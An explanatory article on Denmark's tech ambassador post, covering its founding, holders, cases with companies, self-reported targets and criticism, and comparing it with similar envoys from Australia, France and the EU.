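# Tech ambassadors: government envoys to the technology industry and their use in AI governance

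## Why Denmark appointed an ambassador to technology companies

A tech ambassador is a diplomat who represents a government to technology companies, usually while also working on international rules for technology. Denmark created the first such post in 2017. Its foreign ministry called the policy "techplomacy", by which it meant making technology a priority of foreign and security policy and dealing with companies diplomatically. The first ambassador, Casper Klynge, moved to Silicon Valley, the Californian home of Google, Apple and Facebook. Other governments have since appointed their own envoys, whose duties vary.

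AI was a modest part of the job early on. *What is TechPlomacy?*, an early account of the policy by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, includes "responsible artificial intelligence" near the end of a list of daily topics that begins with cyber security and disinformation. AI governance comes first in the current list, which appears in *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark.

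Tech diplomacy is the general term. The diplomacy scholars Corneliu Bjola and Markus Kornprobst (2025) use it for dealings among states, technology companies and others over new technologies and their rules. Scholars use "digital diplomacy" for diplomats' use of digital tools, such as a foreign minister's posts on social media, but the EU also uses it for its foreign policy on digital matters. Cyber diplomacy deals with security and the conduct of states online, such as whether one state may hack another's power grid, so a cyber ambassador talks mainly to other governments. In practice the jobs overlap. The Danish tech office also handles cyber security, and Denmark and Australia jointly lead a network of cyber and tech ambassadors.

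### An ambassador with no receiving state

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 governs ordinary embassies. Under it, an embassy represents the sending state in the receiving state, protects that state's interests and citizens, negotiates with the host government, lawfully gathers information about the country and reports it home, and promotes friendly relations, including economic and scientific ones. Before an ambassador can start, the sending government must propose a name, which the host may refuse without giving reasons. If the host agrees, the ambassador presents credentials and takes up the post. This formal acceptance is called accreditation. The host must then give the ambassador immunity from its criminal courts and may not enter the embassy without permission. It can end the arrangement at any time by declaring the ambassador unwelcome.

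Hardly any of this carries over to a company. Apple cannot accredit anyone, grant immunity or expel a diplomat from California. The Convention covers relations between states, established by mutual consent, so it places no duty on a company to receive an envoy or to answer one. A foreign ministry that refuses to see an accredited ambassador causes a diplomatic incident, but a company can decline a meeting without causing one, and Klynge soon found that some did. The everyday work of representing, reporting and promoting does carry over. Diplomatic Courier's *The Rise of the Tech Ambassador* likened Klynge's tasks, which included attracting investment from West Coast companies to Denmark, to those of any other diplomat.

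The Convention still matters for the office in California because the United States is the host state there. Denmark can give its own official the rank of ambassador, and the ministry describes the mandate as global, with no receiving state. According to the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador's *Contact* page, the Silicon Valley team works at 299 California Avenue in Palo Alto. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's *Consulate General of Denmark & Innovation Centre Denmark in Silicon Valley* lists the same street address and telephone number.

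Consulates come under a separate treaty, the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations of 1963. It gives consular officers a narrower immunity, limited to official acts, and their functions include furthering commercial and scientific relations and reporting on them. A tech envoy's visits to companies would easily fit that description. The team shares the consulate's address, which suggests that it is also legally part of the consulate but doesn't prove it. Each officer's status depends on how Denmark notified the State Department of the appointment and on what terms the department accepted it. Any legal protection the Danes in Palo Alto have comes from the American government, since the companies they visit cannot grant it.

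### The founding of the post

Anders Samuelsen, then foreign minister, announced the plan in January 2017. He said companies such as Google, Apple and Microsoft "affect Denmark just as much as entire countries". The Local's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role* (2017) repeated the remark when the ministry filled the post on 26 May. Vanian (2017) went further than Samuelsen in *Denmark to Appoint a 'Silicon Valley Ambassador'*, writing that countries were beginning to treat technology companies like nation states.

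Klynge was a career diplomat, serving as ambassador to Indonesia when he was appointed. He had earlier served in Kosovo, Darfur and Helmand province in Afghanistan. In the Mountain View Voice's *Denmark's ambassador to Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice* (2018), he called Palo Alto the most important appointment of his career. Choosing a diplomat with that background over someone from the industry fits the way the government presented the job. Klynge told SBS, in *Denmark ambassador for Silicon Valley* (2017), that traditional diplomacy with countries and organisations would continue alongside the new work.

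The government first set out the purpose of the post in its Foreign and Security Policy Strategy for 2017–18. The mandate covered cyber security, development policy, export and investment promotion, and various domestic policy fields, as well as Denmark's relations with other countries and its work in the EU and international organisations. From the start, the ambassador was expected to raise Danish concerns directly with companies and to influence the international agenda on technology policy. The mandate was global, so the envoy could deal with companies and governments anywhere. The office at first had staff in Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing.

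The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador's *The TechPlomacy Approach*, a later version of the same account with a picture of Jeppe Kofod as foreign minister, omits Beijing and lists only Silicon Valley and Copenhagen. The ambassador's place of residence, the striking feature of the post in 2017, also changed. Some time before it issued its 2024 strategy, the ministry announced that the ambassador would work from Copenhagen from 1 August and leave daily contact with American companies to the team in California. The office's *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement* explains that supply chains, regulation and security questions reached far beyond the West Coast, and that Denmark wanted more contact with its EU partners and with Asia and Africa. Foreign minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen cited "increased technological rivalry" and the growing importance of technology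 issues, above all in the EU.

The USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Fieldnotes from the Bay* reports that the team in California had five diplomats and two interns when the researcher Kristin Eggeling visited in spring 2024. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark gives no separate budget in its descriptions of the office. The ministry's *Job Opening* for a tech adviser in Silicon Valley indicates the office's current priorities. The job covers online platforms and the largest cloud companies, with a focus on AI, data centres, online safety and Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

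### The ministry's argument

The ministry's case starts with the claim that technology now causes many of the problems that foreign policy has to deal with. Automation affects jobs, the mass collection of data affects privacy, and social media affect elections. Connected household devices create openings for hackers. Digital business models escape tax systems designed for factories and shops, and cryptocurrencies affect the global financial order. These problems all cross borders faster than governments can respond.

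The ministry also holds that the economic and political power of the companies behind the technology can "match - or even surpass" that of nation states, while policymakers find it ever harder to keep up. Together, these developments also change relations between states. Great powers compete over AI, and governments dispute the choice of suppliers for 5G mobile networks.

The ministry therefore concludes that traditional diplomatic relations alone no longer seem enough to bring knowledge home and protect Danish interests. In 2020, Klynge, Ekman and Waedegaard wrote that the existing network of embassies does not reach the companies whose decisions matter, a gap they called a "diplomatic deficit". A Danish diplomat in Washington can meet State Department officials and congressional staff, but neither group decides how a social network ranks posts for users in Aarhus.

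Some steps in the argument are stronger than others. Few would dispute that technology causes foreign policy problems, but this is a reason to hire ministry staff who understand technology, not yet a reason to appoint an ambassador. Some of the examples even call for ordinary diplomacy. The taxation of digital companies, for instance, depends on agreements among governments and can't be settled by meeting with companies in Palo Alto.

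The diplomatic deficit is real, but the term overstates it. Danish ministries and regulators could already talk to the large companies, as could the European Commission, and the companies employ people for that purpose. Those contacts mostly concern existing laws or laws being debated in a legislature. An envoy near the headquarters may be able to learn of a product or policy before any law applies to it, and to speak with the people who make the decision. The case for the post therefore rests largely on early information and access to senior people, both of which depend on the companies' willingness to talk.

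The ministry adds a reason particular to Denmark. The EU and the UN rank it among the most digitalised countries in the world, so it depends heavily on services that others design and control. But it has only about six million inhabitants, and a large company loses little by overlooking a market that small. A senior diplomat with a novel title is therefore more useful to Denmark than to a country whose market already attracts companies' attention.

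### How far companies resemble states

A company's market value and a country's gross domestic product (GDP) measure different things, though they are often compared in popular discussion. GDP is what a country produces in one year, while market value is the price investors put on all of a company's future profits. Annual revenue is slightly closer to GDP, but it still overstates the company's size because it includes the cost of everything the company buys from others, whereas GDP counts only the value added. The ministry relies on neither market value nor revenue, and its account of techplomacy contains no other measure of power.

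A more useful test is what a company can decide on its own. It can change what millions of people see, set the rules for speech on its platform, withdraw a service from a country, or choose where to build a data centre. These decisions affect the public, so a government has good reason to want advance notice of them. Samuelsen's version of the comparison, that companies affect Denmark as much as countries do, holds up well.

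Unlike states, technology companies cannot make law, raise taxes or use force within a territory. They are subject to the laws of the states where they operate, and courts can fine them, order them to hand over documents or break them up. A government can sign a treaty that binds its successors, but a company's promise to an ambassador is legally binding only under a contract or statute.

This difference gives Denmark's tech ambassador an advantage that ordinary ambassadors lack. The EU can fine an American company, though not the United States, and the Danish envoy represents a member state that votes on EU law. But large companies also have home governments. If Washington takes up a company's complaint about European rules, the dispute returns to the embassies that techplomacy was meant to supplement.

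### The objection about standing

Klynge met scepticism from the beginning, as The National reported in *How Casper Klynge is reinventing diplomacy as the world's first tech ambassador*. The most serious doubt is that states send ambassadors to those whose authority they recognise, so sending one to a company may suggest that it is a legitimate power to negotiate with, when it is a business that should obey the law like any other. The effect on rules could be worse. Negotiations tend to end in agreement, and the agreement a company can most easily offer is a voluntary commitment. The company then helps to write the standard that applies to it, can drop it later, and can meanwhile cite it as a reason for the legislature to wait.

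Denmark replies that dialogue complements legislation. The 2024 *Strategy for Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, acknowledges the companies' enormous influence but states that "it remains a political responsibility to set the rules and guardrails". It also presents Denmark as a leading supporter of EU legislation on the technology industry. On this view the ambassador gathers information, delivers complaints and explains what Denmark wants, while parliaments and the EU make the rules.

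The reply is sound on legal power. The ambassador has no authority to exempt a company from anything, and Denmark continued to back EU law after it opened the office. The reply deals less well with the companies' standing, since the ministry itself still describes them as wielding power "that rivals nation states" and likens the office to an embassy. A government that wants companies to see themselves as subject to law gains little from that language. The mandate to promote investment adds a practical difficulty, because an envoy who hopes a company will build a data centre in Jutland has a reason to soften criticism of its conduct elsewhere. Private rule-making is still not inevitable, but the safeguard against it is for legislators in Brussels and Copenhagen to keep passing laws, whatever the companies promise the ambassador.

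### The holders of the post

| Holder | Capacity | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Casper Klynge | Tech ambassador | Named 26 May 2017, left early 2020 |
| Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard | Tech ambassador | Named August 2020, left by August 2026 and possibly by April |
| Ditte Bjerregaard | Acting tech ambassador | Dates not established |
| Louise Lund Henneberg | Acting head of the Techplomacy department | In place by 21 August 2026 |

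Klynge left at the beginning of 2020, and the post had no permanent holder for some months. On 25 August, the Danish embassy in China introduced the successor, Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, whose surname was then Engtoft Larsen (ScandAsia, 2020). The new ambassador was 33 and came from the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meetings. According to The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark to get new tech ambassador*, no Dane had become an ambassador at a younger age.

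Her departure is harder to date. The *Meet the Ambassador* page of the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador still named her in July 2026, as did the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's organisation chart of 5 August. Yet by April 2026 the World Economic Forum's *Anne Marie Meldgaard* profile listed her as chief commercial officer of Sparrow Quantum, a Danish company. The biography beneath that title still describes her as ambassador, but biographies often go out of date when people change jobs. Most likely she had left, or had at least arranged to leave, and the ministry had not yet updated its listings.

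An OECD profile, *Ditte Bjerregaard*, and IDSF's *Speaker Profile* both describe Bjerregaard as acting tech ambassador, and the *Speaker Profile* adds that she had spent two years as deputy. Neither profile is dated, so she may have covered for an absence during Engtoft Meldgaard's term or filled the gap after it.

By 21 August 2026, Denmark's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had listed Louise Lund Henneberg on its chart as acting head of Techplomacy. Henneberg, a career diplomat, was previously the office's acting deputy director and led its work on quantum technology, according to V2 Security's *Louise Lund Henneberg*. Based on that chart, Henneberg is still acting head in late 2026, and Denmark has not yet named a third permanent tech ambassador.

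## How the Danish office works and what it has achieved

The Danish office raises Danish cases with companies, reports home on the industry, builds coalitions with other governments and organisations, and promotes exports and investment. According to GovInsider's *Meet the world's first Tech Ambassador*, Klynge originally planned to form partnerships, influence companies' opinions, spot trends early and overhaul the foreign ministry itself. The overhaul is not among the 21 targets that the ministry later set for 2021–2023. The results published against those targets are the main public evidence of what the office does.

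Klynge had a larger staff than the office has had recently. In The Washington Diplomat's *Denmark's First-Ever Ambassador to Silicon Valley* (2018), he counted about a dozen staff in California, four in Copenhagen and three in Beijing, and he was setting up a presence in Nairobi.

### Raising cases with companies

A case starts when a Danish authority has a problem with a company and needs someone there to deal with it. The office finds the right people, explains what Denmark wants and presses for an answer. Klynge told GovInsider that he had a mandate "to disagree, to convince, and to express concern". He could not order a company to do anything, so he could obtain only voluntary changes.

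The ministry wanted at least five such changes in 2021–2023. The *KPI 3* (key performance indicator 3) page of the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador describes three cases. One began with footage of a Danish football star's heart attack, which was spreading on TikTok. The office doesn't name the player, but the description fits Christian Eriksen, who collapsed during Denmark's match against Finland in June 2021. TikTok's main feed shows people videos they haven't searched for, chosen by software that predicts what will hold their attention, as shocking footage of a famous player does. The office immediately put TikTok in contact with unnamed "Danish stakeholders" so that they could limit the spread. It adds that the footage had "until then" been part of the recommendation algorithm, which implies that TikTok stopped recommending it.

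The published account ends there, without details of how quickly TikTok acted, how many people had already seen the footage, or whether TikTok deleted the videos or only stopped promoting them. It is also unclear what the company would have done without the call.

Denmark had no obvious legal way to make TikTok comply. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, was still a proposal in the summer of 2021. But the office had a contact at the company, and because the request came from a government, TikTok knew it was genuine and would have found it awkward to ignore. Agreeing also required little of TikTok, since the request concerned one event and did not affect its business.

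The other two cases also required little of the companies. Google made Greenlandic and Faroese standard languages in its Play Store for Android apps, which helps developers in Greenland and the Faroe Islands. Both languages have so few speakers that Google had little commercial reason to add them, so the office's persistence may well have been decisive. Apple approved CoronaPas, the Danish government's Covid pass app, and the office says it helped to speed up the decision. That was useful during a vaccination campaign, but Apple would probably have approved a government health app anyway, and approving one app faster is barely a change in conduct.

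The government went further under a 2022 political agreement on the media, formally asking the leading platforms in Denmark for more transparency and better access for researchers. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador's *KPI 1* page lists this request among its achievements but mentions no response from the platforms. The EU's DSA gave researchers an enforceable way to get platform data. Jovan Kurbalija, a specialist in digital diplomacy, said in an article on the news site Nordot that a single state like Denmark cannot set policy directions with the largest companies, and that negotiating AI rules with them is the EU's job. A small state can get a company to fix a specific problem when the fix costs the company little, but Denmark needs the EU for anything that affects how a platform makes money.

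### Reporting home

Staff also gather information from companies, civil society and other governments, and send it to Copenhagen in diplomatic cables, which are embassies' reports to their own ministries. Klynge described the office to The Washington Diplomat as a "clearinghouse or forward operating base". He gave GovInsider the example of Uber, which had entered an unprepared market, to show why early warning mattered.

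The office reports in *KPI 6* that it produced about 20 cables and analyses a year, against a target of at least 10. That is about one every two and a half weeks, a modest number for a team located where it is largely to do this work. The office calls the insights "pivotal" to Danish digital policy, but a count of cables can't confirm that, and the office gives no example of a cable that warned a ministry of something in time for it to act.

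The office names policies to which it contributed. In Denmark, these include a white paper with nine principles for relations between democracies and large technology companies, a task force that coordinates technology policy across ministries, and the 2022 digitalisation strategy with its 61 initiatives. In the EU, according to the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador's *KPI 2* page, the office provided insights for the DSA and for the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition among the largest platforms. Many other officials worked on all of these, and an outsider cannot tell which parts came from the Palo Alto office. Still, the office's information probably matters most in shaping such policies, because a law applies to every user of a platform, unlike most favours from a company.

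### Promoting exports and investment

The office's commercial work is its most traditional. It uses its network to make introductions for Danish companies seeking customers in California and American companies considering investments in Denmark. Under Klynge, this work included promoting Danish exports to start-ups in Silicon Valley, according to Diplomatic Courier. The target for 2021–2023 was to contribute to ten specific export opportunities and foreign investments in responsible technology. An export opportunity may never become a sale, so meeting the target would be weak evidence of how much Denmark earned.

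Adam Fejerskov and Robin May Schott of the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) criticised this part of the job in the DIIS policy brief *Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities*. They argued that the ministry should stop "mixing political pushback with commercial thrusts for Danish companies" and give commercial interests less weight than it had in the past.

Klynge put the commercial share at "perhaps only 5 or 10 percent" of his time. That is a fair answer to the charge that the post was really a trade mission, but a weaker answer to Fejerskov and Schott, because he was still asking the same companies for both investment and better behaviour. However, Fejerskov and Schott's brief cites no case of Denmark dropping a complaint to protect a deal, and Klynge's public criticism of the industry grew harsher while he held both responsibilities. The ministry has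 since moved some way towards Fejerskov and Schott's position. The *Current priorities* page of the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador has four headings, covering dialogue with industry, AI and quantum technology, security, and international norms, but none for exports or investment.

### Building coalitions and Tech for Democracy

Denmark tries to make up for its small size by working with others. The office takes part in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, and in the Christchurch Call, in which governments and companies work against terrorist content online. Denmark launched its own flagship initiative, Tech for Democracy, in 2021. The ministry contributed diplomatic contacts, staff time and development aid projects. It held a conference in Copenhagen that November, followed by a "Year of Action" in which governments, companies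 and civil society organisations were to put their intentions into practice.

The conference produced the Copenhagen Pledge, a political commitment to make digital technologies work for democracy and human rights. Signatories filled in a survey, in which they chose any number of six broad commitments and described how they would meet them. *Tech for Democracy*, a review of the initiative by Fejerskov, Pejstrup and Tjalve, counts 202 signatories. Its breakdown lists 98 civil society organisations, 65 companies and other private organisations, 33 national governments and 13 academic institutions, which adds up to 209, perhaps because some signatories chose more than one category. The most popular commitment, chosen by 80 percent of signatories, was to share best practices. Only three signatories explicitly pledged funding as a key part of their work.

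Ten "Action Coalitions" did most of the practical work, on subjects such as online harassment of women, information in elections and civil society's part in the design of AI. One surveyed more than 7,000 civil society organisations in over 100 countries about their digital needs. Another drafted guidance on involving affected communities in assessments of how AI systems affect human rights. The office says it "spearheaded" the formation of all ten. *URU alm. del* (2022), a written answer to parliament from the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a more limited role. It places the coalitions within American-led work connected to the US Summit for Democracy and says the ministry was active in two, on trustworthy information and on gender-based harassment. It also lists smaller projects, including digital security training for human rights defenders in Uganda, Nigeria and Egypt, and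 an online platform in Pakistan that brought migrants into local politics.

The review's best example of dealing with companies concerns Ukraine. After the Russian invasion, the ministry and International Media Support, a Danish organisation that assists journalists, held a series of closed online meetings where Ukrainian officials, civil society and leading technology companies discussed disinformation and Ukraine's specific needs. Fejerskov and colleagues report that concrete measures on monitoring followed, including steps to identify and amplify credible voices, but they do not say which companies acted or how much disinformation this stopped. Still, the meetings gave Ukrainians direct access to people they might otherwise have struggled to reach, and a tech envoy is well placed to provide such access.

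Some companies were deeply involved, but few set aside resources, and many participants struggled to start a dialogue with the industry unless they already had contacts there. According to the reviewers, the more readily companies agree to a proposed change, the less radical it is likely to be, a dilemma that applies to tech diplomacy generally. The Pledge illustrates this, since 65 private organisations could sign it without altering their business. Denmark did little to monitor whether signatories kept their word, and the reviewers concluded that the Pledge's "impact is yet to be seen".

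Participants were more positive about Denmark's role, praising the ministry as flexible and open. The ambassador's networks brought together people other international agencies could not have assembled. Those networks also led to criticism that Denmark was sometimes too close to the industry. Time was also a problem, and one participant said they had needed "a year of preparation before a year of action".

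The review draws on the survey answers, internal documents and more than thirty interviews, so it is much better evidence than a list of achievements. However, it is not fully independent, because DIIS carried it out under a research agreement with the ministry, although its authors take sole responsibility for the content. The review states that it is not a formal evaluation. Many of the interviewees had also taken part in the initiative and wanted it to continue.

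### Getting through to the companies

Klynge expected a friendlier reception than he got. Eight months into the job, he told the Mountain View Voice that some companies had been "very, very difficult to get access to". They were not used to being approached by an ambassador, and he often met scepticism even though he tried not to sound like a regulator. He saw large differences between companies but would not name the difficult ones. He did name one executive, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, as accessible and willing to work on the industry's problems in public.

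Klynge's tone changed as a result. "In the beginning we were playing nice," he said. By then, news had broken that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Klynge told Monocle's *Diplomacy* that the industry had to take much more responsibility, and that people in Silicon Valley constantly complained to him that Europe was out to get their companies. The scandal strengthened the case for his job but did not solve the problem of access to the companies. The Copenhagen Post reported that, around the end of his term, he indicated to the Danish newspaper Politiken that he had found it difficult to have meaningful discussions with them.

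In a blunter brief for DIIS, Fejerskov and Schott wrote that the companies "did not want to engage in diplomatic relations" and that the resulting lack of access to their leaders damaged Denmark's ambitions. They also thought those ambitions were far too broad, because they covered matters beyond Danish influence, such as cyber regulation. They advised the ministry to stop relying on talks with Silicon Valley's leaders and concentrate on the inequalities that technology makes worse. It could do this through the EU, the UN and its existing development partnerships, and by funding research and investigative journalism on the harm that unregulated technologies cause.

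Klynge's statements support them on access, but they go too far in treating the companies as a single group, given his good relations with Microsoft. The later cases suggest that the office may need top executives less than originally assumed. Getting Faroese into an app store takes a product manager with some authority, and a chief executive would probably only pass the request down. Executives matter when a government wants a company to change its strategy, and the office has published no clear success in doing this.

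### From techplomacy to Microsoft

In January 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that Klynge would become its vice president for European government affairs on 1 March. He would run all of the company's European government relations and public policy work from Brussels and report directly to Brad Smith. He stayed in the Danish post, which included representing the government to Microsoft, until the end of February, so he had no break between the two jobs.

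Klynge presented his move to Microsoft as continuity. In *New crew, (almost) same mission*, published four months after he started, he wrote, "I used to help governments better understand the tech industry," and said he was now helping Microsoft understand and support European priorities. The OECD's short profile *Casper Klynge* describes his Microsoft job in the past tense, so he has apparently left the company as well.

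The appointment seems to have attracted little or no published criticism over conflicts of interest, which is surprising. Klynge knew what Danish officials thought about platform regulation, and he joined a company with a large stake in the EU laws then being prepared. He had also singled out his future boss for praise in 2018. There is no sign that he favoured Microsoft while in office, and the praise came a year and a half before the announcement. It is unclear when he and Microsoft began to discuss a job. But a tech ambassador's most useful contacts are also likely future employers, and a waiting period before he joined Microsoft would have protected both Klynge and the ministry from suspicion.

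### The 2021 strategy and its targets

After Klynge left, Jeppe Kofod, then foreign minister, told The Copenhagen Post that Denmark needed a "tech version 2.0" with clearer goals. A new strategy followed in February 2021. Digital Watch's *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy Strategy* (2021) summarises its three priorities as responsible, democratic and secure technological development; Danish security; and global digital rules based on democratic values and human rights. The strategy called for companies to take responsibility in proportion to their size and impact, and announced a tech council to advise the ambassador. Even Fejerskov and Schott found the strategy more critical of the industry than the earlier policy.

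The ministry attached numbered targets to the strategy. The *Responsibility*, *Democracy* and *Security* pages of the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador list 21 of them. The results for five of the eight responsibility targets follow.

| Target for 2021–2023 | Result according to the office |
|---|---|
| 1. Contribute to Danish policy on the industry's business models | Input to a white paper, a task force, the digitalisation strategy and the media agreement |
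| 2. Contribute to international policy for cases where companies fail to meet expectations | Input to the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, ten Action Coalitions, work in international forums |
| 3. Achieve changes in company conduct in at least five cases | Three cases described: Google, TikTok and Apple |
| 6. Produce at least 10 reports or analyses a year | About 20 a year |
| 8. Raise the global profile of Denmark's approach through the media | Press coverage, social media and conference appearances |

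Only the third target requires a company to behave differently. Most of the others concern activities, such as a dialogue with ten European technology companies, a high-level visit to Silicon Valley for NATO and its members, a security discussion between at least 20 like-minded countries and the industry, or the yearly Cyber and Tech Retreat. Nine of the 21 use the word "contributed", which makes them easy to meet because almost any participation counts. For the eighth target, the *KPI 8* page of the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador counts the ambassador's interviews and speeches as results in themselves.

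The ministry also assessed its own work against targets it had set. It says that its conversations led to changes in behaviour but does not say whether it reached five cases. Two or more cases may be confidential, because a company that quietly corrects a mistake may not want a government to publicise it. The office counts the Tech for Democracy review as one of its achievements, although the review includes doubts about the Pledge.

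No outside audit of the 21 targets appears to exist. Members of parliament have asked questions, with limited success. In December 2023 Zenia Stampe, of the Social Liberal Party, asked what progress the ambassador had made in ensuring that large technology companies met their responsibilities and operated on fair terms in Denmark. The foreign minister replied ten days before the targets expired. Rasmussen (2023), in *URU alm. del*, wrote that the ambassador met the companies regularly, raised specific Danish cases and made Denmark's expectations clear, and that this work built on EU legislation. He named no case or target. Parliament's digitalisation committee met Engtoft Meldgaard in person on 8 February 2024, and Rasmussen (2024), in *DIU alm. del*, sent it her speaking notes a week later.

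## How other governments designed their posts

Many governments followed Denmark in appointing envoys for technology, but few copied its post closely. Bjola and Kornprobst (2025), in *Studying Tech Diplomacy*, put the number of countries with tech diplomats at "over two dozen". Their examples include six countries that concentrate on cyber affairs (Australia, Finland, Germany, Estonia, Spain and Sweden) and four that want business, technology and investment from Silicon Valley (Austria, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Israel). The count therefore includes both officials who negotiate on state hacking and officials who court investors, so there are probably far fewer envoys who mainly press companies about their conduct.

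The language of national strategies also suggests that few governments copied the Danish model. Ittelson and Rauchbauer, in *Tech diplomacy practice in the San Francisco Bay Area*, counted terms in six governments' strategies for digital foreign policy. They found "tech diplomacy" or "techplomacy" 25 times in Denmark's strategy of 2021, four times in Australia's, once in Britain's, and never in the French, Dutch or Swiss ones. Attention to AI also varied widely. Britain's strategy of 2023 mentions it 55 times, Switzerland's 53 times, and Denmark's once.

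The posts differ mainly in whom the envoy deals with most, where the envoy is based, which subjects the mandate covers, and whether the sending government can regulate the companies.

| Sender | Main counterparts | Base | Subjects | Power to regulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Companies, EU partners | Copenhagen, with a team in Silicon Valley | AI, quantum technology, security, platforms | National law, but mainly through the EU |
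| Australia | Other governments | Canberra | Cyber security, critical technology | National law |
| France | Other governments, international bodies, platforms | Paris | All digital policy, including AI | National law and through the EU |
| EU | Companies, American officials and legislators | San Francisco | EU digital law and standards | The European Commission enforces EU law directly |
| United Kingdom | Companies, investors | San Francisco | Innovation, AI and other new technologies | National law |
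| Austria | Companies, investors | San Francisco | Business, investment, human rights | National law, but mainly through the EU |
| Brazil | Companies, other diplomats | San Francisco | Innovation, digital governance | National law |

### Australia's cyber ambassador

Australia's post predates Denmark's, so it cannot be a copy. Julie Bishop, then Australia's foreign minister, announced in November 2016 that Tobias Feakin would become its first ambassador for cyber affairs, two months before Samuelsen made the Danish plan public. Portugal also appointed a cyber ambassador in 2016, according to *Quel ambassadeur pour le numérique en 2025 ?* (2025), a comparison of such posts by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique. The Portuguese ambassador's job did not include direct dialogue with companies. Feakin's job was broader, ranging from global security to the digital economy.

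In 2020 the government added "critical technology" to Feakin's title. The term covers technologies, such as AI and quantum computing, that can affect a country's security and prosperity. Security still dominated Australia's 2021 strategy, in which Ittelson and Rauchbauer found "cyber" 479 times and "artificial intelligence" ten times. Brendan Dowling succeeded Feakin in 2023 and still held the post in July 2025.

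Australia leaves most of the commercial work to other offices. Its consulate general in San Francisco looks for investment, while its trade commission helps Australian start-ups get established there. Critics of Denmark's post at DIIS wanted a similar separation. The weakness of the Australian design is that an ambassador living in Canberra is too far away to have many chances to hear about a product before its launch. This may help explain why Australia puts effort into a yearly meeting in California.

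### France's digital ambassador

France already had an envoy for the "information society" in 2006, but did not give an envoy the task of talking to platforms until 2017. David Martinon, a career official with no technical background, became special representative for international digital negotiations in 2013. At first he dealt only with internet governance, meaning the rules and bodies that keep the network running, such as the organisation that manages domain names. He took on cyber security in 2015.

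In November 2017 the French government made Martinon ambassador for digital affairs. *Techplomacy*, an early comparison of the Danish and French posts, gives his new title as ambassador for cyber-diplomacy and the digital economy. Renaissance Numérique is more likely to be right, because it dates that title to 2015 and cites the 2017 decree for the digital affairs title. *Techplomacy* also quotes the foreign ministry's instruction to him "to conduct direct dialogue with the big US digital platforms". Denmark had announced its plan for a tech ambassador ten months earlier and may well have inspired the instruction. But France added this task to an existing post, along with terrorist content and the manipulation of information, on which a government can do little without the platforms' help.

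Martinon's best-known achievement is the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a set of nine principles that President Emmanuel Macron presented on 12 November 2018. By then Martinon had handed over to Henri Verdier, a technologist who had co-founded a data company and run the government's digital department. Denmark, by contrast, had chosen a diplomat, Klynge. Verdier's 2019 instructions covered cyber security, internet governance, human rights and the French language online, and the influence of French companies. He stayed until 2025, according to Open Government Partnership's *Henri Verdier*.

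The French ambassador's post covered AI before its title mentioned it. According to an official description on Vie publique, a French government website, the ambassador was responsible for leading international negotiations on France's place in the development and regulation of AI. Verdier also ran a working group on global AI governance before the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. That July, as France prepared to replace him, Renaissance Numérique advised against the title "ambassador for AI and digital affairs" because it might reduce a broad mandate to one subject.

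The government chose such a title anyway. On 10 December 2025 it named Clara Chappaz, a former minister for AI and digital affairs, as ambassador for digital affairs and AI, under a decree cited by HATVP (2026), the French authority on ethics in public office. By late July 2026 Chappaz was becoming an adviser to Macron (Satellifacts, *Clara Chappaz*, 2026). Adrien Abecassis, who had directed policy initiatives at the Paris Peace Forum, took over the post and its title on 24 August (Satellifacts, *Adrien Abecassis*, 2026). The think tank's worry about the name seems exaggerated, because "digital affairs" is still in it and AI companies can now see whom to call. The turnover is more damaging, because Abecassis is the third holder since the summer of 2025 and contacts at companies take time to build.

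The French ambassador also has less influence within the government than the title suggests. France has about twenty ambassadors for themes such as global health and sport, and Renaissance Numérique found that other departments of the foreign ministry often gave the digital ambassador little attention or bypassed him. The president's office led work on the AI summit. In June 2025 the ambassador's team had seven full-time posts, including an apprentice and an intern. Ittelson and Rauchbauer had earlier reported 30 diplomats, a figure that probably includes people who worked on digital matters elsewhere in the ministry.

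### The EU office in San Francisco

The EU opened its San Francisco office in September 2022, sharing premises with the Irish consulate. Its first head, Gerard de Graaf, had spent more than thirty years at the European Commission, where he was responsible for the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. He still led the office in July 2025. The office comes under the EU's delegation in Washington, which is in effect its embassy, and coordinates with Brussels.

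De Graaf's main task was to explain European law to the companies it applied to and help them work out what the two acts required. The office also promotes European technical standards, follows the EU's technology talks with the American government, and keeps in touch with academics and California's legislators. Contact with the legislators is useful because California passes its own technology laws, and companies would rather not build separate products for California and the EU.

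A company has a stronger reason to meet the EU's San Francisco office than to meet a national envoy, because the Commission can investigate and fine the largest platforms. De Graaf had also helped to prepare the law, and a manager who misunderstands it may cost the company a great deal of money. But a company may tell a Danish diplomat about a half-finished product or an internal dispute and hide it from a Commission official, whose colleagues enforce the rules. The EU envoy also has less room to bargain, because he can't promise leniency on behalf of investigators in Brussels. A national envoy may be better placed to get early warnings and small favours.

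The office was part of a wider policy. In July 2022 the EU's foreign ministers adopted conclusions on "digital diplomacy", meaning foreign policy on digital matters, which required the agreement of all 27 member states. Denmark could offer the others five years' experience of dealing with technology companies, and as a small market it had much to gain from a common policy. It is hard to judge how far Danish persuasion produced the agreement, since other governments wanted it too.

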